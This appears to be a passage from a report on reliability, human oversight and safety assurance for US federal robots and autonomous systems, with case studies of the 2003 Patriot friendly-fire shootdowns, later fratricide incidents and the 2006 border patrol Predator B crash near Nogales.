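# Robots and autonomous systems in US federal missions: reliability, human oversight and safety assurance before deployment

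## Federal robots, and what reliability, safety and assurance mean

US federal agencies use robots and autonomous vehicles for work that is too dangerous, too far away or sometimes too fast for people. An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions for some period without a person directing each one. A boat that steers itself around other traffic is autonomous, but a bomb-disposal robot that moves only when a technician pushes a joystick is not. Many machines are partly autonomous, driving themselves over the easy stretches while a person takes over for the hard parts.

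The armed services use such machines to guard airspace and, increasingly, to work beside crewed ships. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) that the Navy has had little success turning decades of research into acquisition programs. Customs and Border Protection flies uncrewed aircraft along the land and sea borders. NASA's Mars rovers choose parts of their own route because a radio signal from Earth takes minutes to arrive. Emergency teams send small ground robots up to suspected bombs and into collapsed buildings. In nuclear cleanup, the Department of Energy and its contractors use remotely operated arms and crawlers where radiation would injure a worker.

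Someone has to decide that each of these machines is good enough before it is used. Engineers split that judgment into several parts, using words that most people treat as almost interchangeable.

### Reliable, safe and assured

A robot's reliability is the probability that it does its task without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. If a sidewalk parcel-delivery robot breaks down once every 500 hours on average, at a constant rate, its chance of getting through a ten-hour shift is e^(−10/500), or about 98 percent. Its chance of getting through 500 hours is e^(−1), or about 37 percent. A reliability figure therefore has to include a duration, and it is of little use unless it also specifies conditions such as weather and terrain.

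A delivery robot that always arrives but sometimes hits people on the way is reliable but unsafe. The problem won't appear in its delivery log, because a trip on which it hits someone still counts as a delivery. A robot that stops whenever anything moves within ten metres is safe but unreliable, since it will rarely hurt anyone but will make few deliveries. Reliability and safety are more closely linked in an aircraft, because it cannot stop in mid-air to wait for help.

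Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and a safe system as one whose risk is below the level that society tolerates. No machine is perfectly safe under this definition, and the tolerable level of risk depends on the setting. The report gives the example of an airplane, for which that level differs between commercial and military service.

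A hazard is a condition that can lead to injury, death or serious damage. The delivery robot's blind spot below its front camera is a hazard even when nobody is standing in it. Rodriguez (2012), in the conference presentation *MIL-STD-882E*, describes how the Pentagon's system-safety standard grades each hazard by severity and probability together. If the blind spot could lead to a death, and such an accident is unlikely but possible during the robot's life, the risk is "serious". If the accident is likely to happen at some time in that life, the risk is "high". The grade determines who may accept the risk. Under the rules Rodriguez described, a program manager could accept a medium risk, but only the top acquisition official of the service or agency could accept a high one. Since 2007 the department has required this acceptance before exposing people to a known hazard, so the rule covers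 field tests as well as deployment.

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, uses the term similarly. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* applies the term to all the work and documents that together justify calling the risks acceptable. A robot's thousand uneventful deliveries are evidence, but they give assurance only with an argument that connects them to the safety claim. That argument has to account for details such as where the trips took place, how many children were nearby, and whether the software has changed since. Engineers call a structured, written argument of this kind an assurance case (or safety case).

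Verification and validation are the two kinds of checking that support the argument. Suppose the robot's specification requires it to stop for any obstacle taller than 30 centimetres. Verification checks that the system meets the specification, so engineers put boxes in its path and measure where it stops. Validation checks that the specification fits the real need. This one does not, because the outstretched leg of someone sitting on the sidewalk is lower than 30 centimetres, and the robot could run over it even after passing every verification test.

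All of this evidence holds only for the operating conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic and tasks) for which the system has been assessed. An engineer can learn little about how a robot will handle snow in Boston from trials on dry sidewalks in Phoenix. The National Academies point out that a safety case depends on the machine working in surroundings like those its designers considered. That assumption is hard to meet in several federal missions. Nobody can survey the inside of a collapsed building in advance, and on a battlefield the enemy tries to create conditions that the designers did not foresee.

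### Three forms of supervision

If people doubt a machine, they can have a person supervise it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each critical action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises during the task, although somebody chose the task, place and limits beforehand.

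A single machine can switch between them. The guidebook's example is a cargo vehicle that drives itself on clear roads. When it detects a construction crew ahead, it pulls over and signals a control room. A remote operator then steers it past the roadworks, and it resumes driving itself. Testers therefore have to examine the handovers as well as the driving, including what happens when no one responds to the vehicle's signal.

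When applied to weapons, the label "human in the loop" refers only to the choice of target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists "fire and forget" missiles among human-in-the-loop weapons because a person selects the target, even though the missiles guide themselves after launch.

The right arrangement depends first on the time available. If a child steps out 1.5 metres ahead of a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, the robot has one second to avoid a collision. In that second, a remote operator would have to notice the child, decide what to do and press a button, and the command would have to cross a mobile network. Requiring a person to approve the braking would make a collision almost certain. But at the edge of a six-lane road, the robot can wait a minute while someone checks the traffic.

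What the operator can see matters just as much. If a robot's only camera misses a cyclist and the operator sees only that camera's picture, the operator's approval adds very little. This problem already exists in commercial service. GAO's *Drone Deliveries Expected to Increase Substantially As Concerns About Safety Remain* (2026) describes delivery drones that often fly out of their operator's sight, so the operator relies on other means to detect and avoid collisions. Even with a good view, people who supervise machines are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They may also have little time to check, since a person who divides an hour equally among twenty robots gives each three minutes.

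The need for prior approval also depends on whether the action can be undone. A robot can recover from a wrong turn in a few minutes, but a collision or a missile launch is permanent. Prior approval is worth the delay when an action is irreversible and there is time to review it. The hard case is an irreversible action with no time for review, such as shooting down an incoming missile. People then have to exercise judgment earlier, when they decide where to switch the machine on, what it may engage and when it must stop. US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, allows for this. The Congressional Research Service explains that the directive requires human judgment over the use of force, which need not mean manual control of the weapon.

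According to the Department of Defense, one of the main challenges of testing is that responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester when a machine acts physically without human control. Nobody will be present to catch a mistake, so safety assurance has to rely more on evidence gathered before deployment.

### Components that learn from data

A learned component is a part, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. A machine can be autonomous without one. For example, the cargo vehicle's route planner might run entirely on rules that programmers wrote. But learned components are hard to avoid in vision, because nobody has written workable rules for recognising a pedestrian in an array of pixels.

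To train a pedestrian detector for the delivery robot, engineers collect n images, x₁ to xₙ, and give each a correct label, y₁ to yₙ. The network is a function f with a great many adjustable numbers, together written θ, often millions or billions of them. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong the network's answer is on one image. Training adjusts θ step by step to make the average loss small:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

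That expression includes only the n collected images, so it does not directly constrain what the network does with any other image. The process produces a long list of numbers that no one can read as instructions. Three difficulties for assurance follow.

A learned component has no line-by-line specification. Developers of conventional aircraft software break a requirement on the whole aircraft into requirements on each system and then on each piece of software, and they show at every step that the lower requirements cover the higher one. The FAA acknowledges that designers cannot do this with a learned component, because they cannot trace thousands of numerical weights back to a requirement. An inspector can find the line of code that makes the delivery robot brake at half a metre, but no weight in its detector corresponds to "people in wheelchairs count as pedestrians". The National Academies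 conclude that the set of training examples is in effect the specification. A gap in the examples is therefore a gap in the specification, and reading the network will not reveal it. Failure analysis is also harder, because the usual method of listing the ways each part can fail and tracing the consequences assumes that engineers can name the failures in advance.

A model's behaviour can also shift on inputs that its training data did not cover, which makes it untrustworthy there. According to the National Academies, coverage is hard to determine because every image is far from every other when measured pixel by pixel, and because many projects use data gathered for another purpose. Existing methods also have trouble recognising that a new input is unlike the training data. Even changes that people cannot see can cause errors. In one well-known demonstration, a network classified a photograph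 of a school bus as an ostrich after researchers altered it slightly.

The National Academies compared the 97.0 percent accuracy of an image-recognition network with an error rate of one in a billion, a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose, because the network dates from 2019 and its errors are counted per picture, while aviation engineers usually state their figure per hour of flight. Even so, if a camera takes ten pictures a second and the network misreads 3 percent of them, it makes an error about every three seconds. If the errors were independent, the robot could cope by comparing several pictures before it acted. Errors on unfamiliar objects are not independent, however. A network that fails to recognise a person under a large umbrella in one picture will probably fail in the next fifty. This is the reason to add a different kind of sensor, such as radar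 or lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and to design the whole system on the assumption that the detector will sometimes be wrong.

Retraining can also invalidate earlier safety evidence. Suppose the delivery robot does badly in snow, and its makers retrain the detector with snowy pictures. Training may change any of the weights, so behaviour on dry sidewalks may change too, and last year's trials were of a network the robot no longer uses. The FAA separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing while they operate. Each new version of a learned system must go through safety assurance again, which limits how often a manufacturer can update it. No one can approve every version of a learning system, and the FAA regards this problem as a matter for research. Pentagon policy likewise requires a weapon to be tested again if machine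 learning changes how it operates.

The best remedy for unfamiliar inputs is to notice them in service, collect them and retrain the network, as the National Academies recommend. But each round of retraining weakens the evidence that justified deployment. A trustworthy, low-effort way to assure a revised network again would ease this conflict considerably, and the FAA lists sufficient and proportionate methods for revisions among the things it still needs.

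The FAA expects its top-level rules to remain adequate for fixed learned components. These rules require equipment to perform its intended function and the designer to reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level. However, the agency considers its detailed guidance on how to show that software meets those rules inadequate for these components.

### Who approves what

No single US authority approves federal robots. In the armed services, the program office that develops a machine manages its hazards, and testers then run an operational test, in which the intended users try the machine under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for such tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials under Directive 3000.09. The directive does not cover unarmed machines, but the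 Department of Defense advises testers to apply its principles to them. The FAA certifies civil aircraft by formally finding that a design meets its safety requirements, and it asks for more evidence where failure would do more harm. A company that delivers parcels by drone needs the FAA's permission, while the Army judges the airworthiness of its own drones. NASA reviews and approves its own missions, and no outside regulator certifies the driving software of a Mars rover. Civilian agencies decide on their own uses of AI under guidance from the White House budget office, which replaced its 2024 rules in April 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

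The official who approves a system often depends on a contractor for the evidence. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. None of the four was systematically collecting lessons from such purchases, such as which contract terms on testing and data rights had worked. All four agreed to start. Such contract terms matter a great deal for a learned component, because its training data is the nearest thing it has to a specification, and an agency cannot inspect that data without the right to see it.

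## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: operators who could not check the machine

The Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. It can track, classify and fire on a target with very little human direction. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two losses, the pilot of a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto the aircraft. Soldiers had the authority to stop both fatal launches, but they had little chance of learning that the targets were friendly.

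Patriot's computer followed criteria that engineers had programmed into it, so the opacity of neural networks does not explain these deaths.

### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a truck-mounted control cabin, where two soldiers sit at radar screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. When the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it by its speed, path, altitude and response to an electronic challenge, according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. Possible labels include aircraft, ballistic missile and anti-radiation missile. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar signals, so a crew that sees one approaching is probably its target.

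The electronic challenge is called identification friend or foe (IFF). A ground station sends a signal, and a device on a friendly aircraft replies with a code. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted code, Mode 4. A correct reply identifies the aircraft as friendly. A missing reply is ambiguous, because neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken device sends one.

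Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Army air defence for more than 35 years, describes Patriot's two firing modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system will not fire until an operator authorises it (human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop). Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an early 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and misidentification is much more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles left operators too little time to control each step of an interception.

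In 2003 the Patriot batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of independent advisers to the Pentagon, noted in its review of Patriot's performance that the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

### The Tornado, 23 March

The fullest public account of the Tornado's loss is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the air force's board of inquiry. At 02:48 local time, two Tornados were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading directly towards them. The system challenged the track by IFF and got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide whether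 to fire. They did, and the interceptor killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

The computer mislabelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its classification criteria were too broad. Engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado coming in to land fit them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. This was a failure of validation, because the computer applied its criteria correctly but they did not suit a battery with friendly jets landing nearby. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software's part in military accidents, cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's finding that operational tests had already revealed the risk of such a mix-up. The Army had not corrected the problem or covered it in operator training.

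IFF should have caught the error. The Tornado's ground crew had checked its Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit display did not show. The aircrew could follow the procedure for flying without IFF only if they knew about the fault. On the ground, the battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although they might not have helped if the Tornado's whole IFF unit had lost power.

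The battery also lacked its own communications equipment, which was still on the way from the United States. The crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought that with this picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. Waiting alone might have prevented the shootdown, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Pentagon news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense".

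### The F-16, 24 March

A day later, about 30 miles south of Najaf, Iraq, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to a Central Command statement carried in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking the F-16 but may have thought the radar was Iraqi.

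What happened inside the battery is less clear. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a thinly sourced account, reports that the crew was sheltering from mortar fire and had left the system on automatic. If so, nobody was supervising it. Ding writes that Patriot radars had locked onto friendly aircraft often enough that pilots feared flying in airspace the system covered.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

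After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The second fatal shootdown happened under this arrangement.

Two F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. According to Central Command's summary of its investigation, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and alerted the battalion's command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for its position. Each unit's report made the others more confident that the track was a missile.

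Ding explains that Patriot radars close to one another and following the same aircraft could create false missile paths, or "ghost tracks". A second report adds almost nothing if one disturbance misleads both radars, so agreement between neighbouring batteries was weak evidence of a real missile. Operators should have gained much less confidence from it than they did.

According to Hawley, the officer in charge at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. In the Post's version, the centre simply ordered the launch of two missiles. If Hawley is right, a routine command to prepare had the effect of an order to fire under the standby rule, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

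*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) adds details from largely unnamed Army sources. Riggs, a television reporter, had accompanied the same Patriot battalion before and during the invasion. The screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery itself. The soldiers could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but they had only seconds, and the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

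It is still uncertain what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that operators had mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley believes that interference had produced a track of a missile that did not exist, and that the interceptor flew toward it, searched with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. Investigators had little data to settle the matter because, according to Riggs's sources, none of the battalion's electronic recorders were working.

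### Why the power to intervene was not control

In both shootdowns, a person could have stopped the launch. The Tornado case is the stronger evidence against treating human approval as a sufficient safeguard, since by the British account the crew themselves decided to fire. Their decision added little protection because nearly everything they knew about the target came from the computer they were supposed to be checking. The Defense Science Board found that crews were commonly isolated in this way, that the links between American air defence systems were far weaker than people assumed, and that a battery could be "very much alone".

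The crews were also looking for something very rare. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the system recognises every real missile but raises a false missile alarm on a fraction f of friendly sorties. The share of alarms that are real is then

9 / (9 + 41,000 f)

If f is one in a thousand, the system raises 41 false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so only 18 percent of its alarms are real. If f is one in ten thousand, 69 percent are real. These figures are only illustrative, because the true value of f is unknown, but they show how a classifier that is right about 99.9 percent of friendly flights could still be wrong most times it reported a missile. The Defense Science Board made a similar point about IFF. With some 60 batteries deployed, Patriots had potentially millions of opportunities to observe a friendly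 aircraft, so even a very rare failure could kill someone.

The board found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. An internal Army briefing described electronic identification as having "low reliability", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

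Hawley puts more weight on what automation does to the people who supervise it. Operators who only monitor a system gradually become less aware of what it is doing. They are slower to notice problems and to take over, and long periods of faultless operation lead them to skip checks. An Army general summed up the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Patriot's design made that minute harder because its automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence a decision without taking over the whole engagement.

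Hawley writes that for about two decades the rules had required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it. In practice, developers and commanders could meet the requirement by putting someone in the operator's seat. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, which raises the same problem of deciding what counts.

Hawley is not a neutral witness, having warned the Army about this problem in 1992. The warning remained an unpublished working paper until Hawley, Mares and Giammanco made it public after the war in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005). But the diagnosis has other support. The British board also listed training and firing doctrine among the causes, and the Defense Science Board criticised an operating routine that was largely automatic and taught operators to trust the software.

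The specialists disagree more about the remedy. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have done much with so little time and information, and blames a development process in which soldiers tried the system only when it was nearly finished and too late to change the basic design. Hawley shares that criticism of development but also wants crews with far more expertise, while warning that people are poor at supervising automation however well the Army trains them.

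Three incidents can't separate the effects of bad data, short deadlines and misplaced trust, because all three were present together. Riggs's reporting offers a rough comparison. About 100 miles south of the battery that shot down the F/A-18, another crew saw their screen reclassify the second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. They had orders to launch, but they also had more time, and their officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The next day the first battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but they no longer trusted the system and held fire.

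So soldiers from the same battalion, using the same equipment, made the opposite decision when they had time to look or a reason to doubt. Riggs also reports hundreds of false missile tracks over the war. If that is right, crews ignored or rejected nearly all of them, so it is unlikely that they simply followed the machine's output. They failed when a false track looked credible and they had little time to decide. This evidence is anecdotal and mostly anonymous, but it favours giving operators time and independent information over merely giving them more authority.

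Institutional habits also affect how far operators defer to the machine. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, a ship-based air defence system, and treats training, processes and policies as the main influences on that deference. But Aegis crews have made grave errors too. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and wrong data from the system may have misled the people making the decisions. In one reconstruction that Ding discusses, the system had automatically given the airliner's old track number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Sailors who looked up that number would have read the wrong aircraft's altitude, which would explain why several of them reported that the airliner was descending.

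### When there is no time to ask

An attacker who fires several missiles at once can leave too little time for human approval. If a proper check of one track takes 20 seconds and the crew has a minute to decide, it can check only three missiles that arrive together, working one at a time. If ten arrive, seven go unchecked, and the crew must either let the computer engage them or let them through. Despite criticism of Patriot, Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack requires a high degree of automation. An operator who trusts the machine too little in such an attack can also get people killed.

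Patriot's record against its intended targets supports this view. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine ballistic missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Taking Patriot off automatic for the whole war might have saved three airmen, but it would have endangered the troops those interceptions protected.

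The same limit applies to a person who supervises several vehicles, where the average workload is a poor guide to the danger. Suppose each of n vehicles independently needs the operator's full attention for a fraction p of the time. The chance that at least two need it at the same moment is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

If each vehicle independently needs help 5 percent of the time, an operator with ten vehicles will have two or more needing help at once about 9 percent of the time. Doubling the fleet to twenty roughly triples that, to about 26 percent. These figures are optimistic for combat, because an enemy salvo makes all the demands arrive together. A limit such as "ten vehicles per operator" therefore means little unless it also specifies how often the vehicles need help, how urgently, and whether one event can set off many requests.

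The strongest objection to Patriot's settings in 2003 is that they suited a different war. The Defense Science Board accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic routine. But Iraq fired few missiles, and the sky was full of friendly aircraft, with more than 4,000 sorties for every missile engaged, so a battery could often have waited for a better identification. A commander who chooses the mode in advance, however, may choose wrongly. The board expected future wars to be harder, with Patriot facing missiles and aircraft at the same time. A crew would then need to be cautious because the sky was crowded, but a missile salvo would leave it no time.

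### What the Army changed

The most drastic change came during the war, after the F/A-18's loss, when the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They then needed specific permission from the Air Force for every shot. Patriot killed no more friendly aircraft in that war, but it did not fire again either. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such permission to be practical, and considers it luck that no more came. The lack of further friendly kills therefore does not prove that the rule was a good one. The Air Force still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

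Over the following years the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added more oversight to the decisions before a launch, and changed the software and displays. Trainers introduced scenarios like those of 2003 and taught operators to question the computer's classification. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, developed a training tool for the same kind of decision.

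Hawley reports that the gains were partial. The Army had not lengthened training substantially, and soldiers still moved on to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In operational tests of new Patriot software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events did not follow the script. Practicing for the failures of 2003 seems to have prepared crews mainly for those specific failures.

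Some of the most promising changes would give the battery better information before the crew's minute to decide began, without requiring more judgment from the operator. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended testing every aircraft's IFF by radio challenge after take-off and rewiring the Tornado so that any IFF failure would set off a cockpit warning. The Defense Science Board called for a fix to Mode 4 and for protected corridors for returning aircraft.

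### Friendly fire since 2003

In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18, whose two aviators survived, and nearly hit a second over the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Yemen's Houthi forces had just fired a volley of drones and anti-ship missiles, earlier than the crew expected. Abraham (2026) reports in *Iran war* that Navy investigators blamed insufficient joint training, weak internal checks and poor cohesion among the units. Those findings resemble the ones from 2003, although they concern how people worked together more than faults in automatic classification.

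The war with Iran that began in 2026 has brought more losses, but the evidence so far does not tie them to automated air defences. On 2 March, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could easily be read as ground-based missiles. Later press accounts, summarised in Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*, pointed to a single piloted Kuwaiti fighter. On 4 December, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reported Central Command's preliminary assessment that the cause was "incorrect targeting"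 by another US aircraft.

A different kind of Patriot accident occurred on 9 March, when an explosion over a residential district of Bahrain injured 32 people. Bahrain and the United States both blamed an Iranian drone. Bahrain later acknowledged to Reuters that a Patriot missile was involved. In Arms Control Wonk's *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, independent researchers concluded that the damage was consistent with an interceptor's warhead detonating at low altitude. They also identified a US-operated battery whose position matched the missile's path.

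## The 2006 border patrol drone crash: remote control and self-certified aircraft

On 25 April 2006 a Customs and Border Protection (CBP) drone on night patrol crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody. The aircraft was a Predator B, a turboprop with a 66-foot wingspan that can weigh up to 10,000 pounds and fly for more than 30 hours. Its manufacturer, General Atomics, flew and maintained it under contract. The crash was the first unmanned aircraft accident investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents (NTSB, 2007).

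Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who supervised a computer's decisions, the Nogales pilot controlled the aircraft directly and shut down its engine without realizing it.

### From a frozen screen to a stopped engine

According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the pilot worked in a ground control station at an Army airfield in Sierra Vista, which had two nearly identical consoles. A pilot flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent usually ran the camera from the other. Each console had a "condition lever". On the console controlling the aircraft, the forward position sent fuel to the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and normally stayed in the middle position, which locked the iris.

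Before take-off, a technician could not link the first console to the aircraft. On the advice of the manufacturer's support staff, the technician swapped the main processor cards between the consoles. Both consoles then worked, and the drone left almost two hours late.

The accident pilot began a second turn at the controls at 03:00. Shortly afterward, the data on the first console froze, and the pilot decided to move to the second. The checklist called for a pilot in each seat and for matching the new console's levers to the old one's. The pilot, who admitted to being in a hurry, did not use the checklist. Control passed to the second console at 03:32:57 with its lever still in the middle position, and the engine stopped receiving fuel. Four seconds later, an engine-out warning appeared on one of the displays.

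Nobody in the station understood the warning. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to CBP explains that the second console's main display did not normally show engine data, because a camera operator does not need it. A lower display showed the warning among several others, which were not ordered by urgency. Every fault set off the same tone, and the technician who heard it assumed that the satellite link had dropped.

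The pilot saw the aircraft losing height and wrongly thought the second console had frozen too. The NTSB concluded that a pilot who quickly diagnosed the problem should have been able to restart the engine. Instead, the crew switched off the ground transmitter so that the drone would follow its emergency program. All data from the aircraft stopped at 03:35:03, two minutes after the warning.

### What the drone did without a pilot

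A drone has "lost link" when it no longer receives commands from the ground. The Predator was programmed to fly a preset route until someone restored the link. According to the NTSB, it would normally turn to a set heading, climb at full power for 51 seconds, fly to a point 2.5 nautical miles away and then follow a series of waypoints. It could not land by itself, so if nobody restored the link, it would fly until it ran out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route.

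This was a reasonable way to handle two frozen consoles, but not a stopped engine. The program needed engine power to keep the aircraft high enough for its radio link, which required a direct line of sight to the ground station. On battery power, the drone also shut down its satellite link, which was the only other way to send it commands, and its transponder, which reports its identity and altitude to air traffic control. An instructor reached the station and saw that the levers were in the wrong positions, but by then the drone was too low for the radio link. It glided for about 17 minutes and hit a hillside about 11,000 feet below its assigned altitude.

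The lost-link plan had faults that could have endangered people even if the engine had kept running. A contractor had picked the waypoints using a satellite-image website, where some pictures were one to three years old. CBP checked the waypoints on the same website, so its check could not reveal houses missing from those images. Another pilot had set the initial lost-link altitude at 9,000 feet, although the drone's protected airspace began at 14,000 feet. The NTSB found that pilots did not know where the aircraft would first go or how a wrong altitude setting could affect the flight.

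The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the FAA says that CBP routinely changed the route without telling air traffic controllers. The controllers expected the drone to fly home, as it had after earlier losses of contact, and a supervisor waited about 45 minutes for news of its landing. Neither the pilot nor the controllers declared an emergency, although a five-ton aircraft had descended into airspace open to other traffic. The control centre did not report an accident either. Its manager reasoned that this could not be an aircraft accident because nobody had boarded the aircraft, and the official definition did start from the moment of boarding.

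### Cause, training and the repeated lockups

The NTSB named two probable causes, the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor from the control station. It found that the unresolved console lockups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance and CBP's inadequate oversight contributed to the crash.

The NTSB counted 3,571 flying hours for the pilot, including 519 on the earlier Predator A, whose console has no condition lever, and only 27 on the Predator B. CBP required 200 hours on unmanned aircraft but did not specify the model. The pilot had also missed five parts of the training course, including the one on handing over control in flight. A CBP official who was still in training had verbally approved the pilot to fly, provided that an instructor was in the room. During the emergency the instructor was in another building, and the pilot called for help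 by mobile phone. Ten days after the crash, the Air Force officer responsible for approving the pilot's training refused to approve it.

The lockups were a warning, but CBP and General Atomics had come to tolerate them. The station's log recorded 16 since mid-December 2005, including two just before this flight. Staff usually restarted the system without finding the cause. Each lockup in flight created another opportunity for a mistake at the second console. If a hurried pilot forgot the lever one time in twenty, the chance of at least one engine shutdown over 16 switches would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56 percent. This overstates the risk because some of the lockups happened on the ground, but a backup that a crew needs every week or two has to be much safer than one it needs once in ten years.

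Swapping the processor cards made the backup even less trustworthy. The NTSB accepted the swap as a way to locate a fault, but not as a repair that cleared the aircraft to fly, because swapping the cards could move the fault to the second console.

The lever was a known hazard, or should have been, because a very similar drone flown for the Coast Guard had lost its engine in July 2004 after a switch between operating positions. That crew restarted the engine. Putting the pilot's omission first among the causes therefore gives too little weight to the design. An interlock that blocks the transfer when the levers are in different positions works even if the pilot forgets the checklist in an emergency. That change was proposed after the crash, but the NTSB could not judge whether it had worked because CBP and General Atomics had not released the details.

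The NTSB issued 22 recommendations. The 17 addressed to CBP began with design changes to prevent accidental engine shutdowns and rank warnings by urgency. Others called for a backup pilot, a way to restart the engine without the direct radio link, and lost-link routes that avoided people and ended in a safe place to crash. The five addressed to the FAA included keeping transponders powered when an engine fails and holding regular meetings between drone crews and controllers. CBP had already tightened its procedures and training by then, but its consoles still froze. In November 2006, another of its Predators ran off a runway after a console lockup and a camera fault.

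### Who judged the aircraft fit to fly

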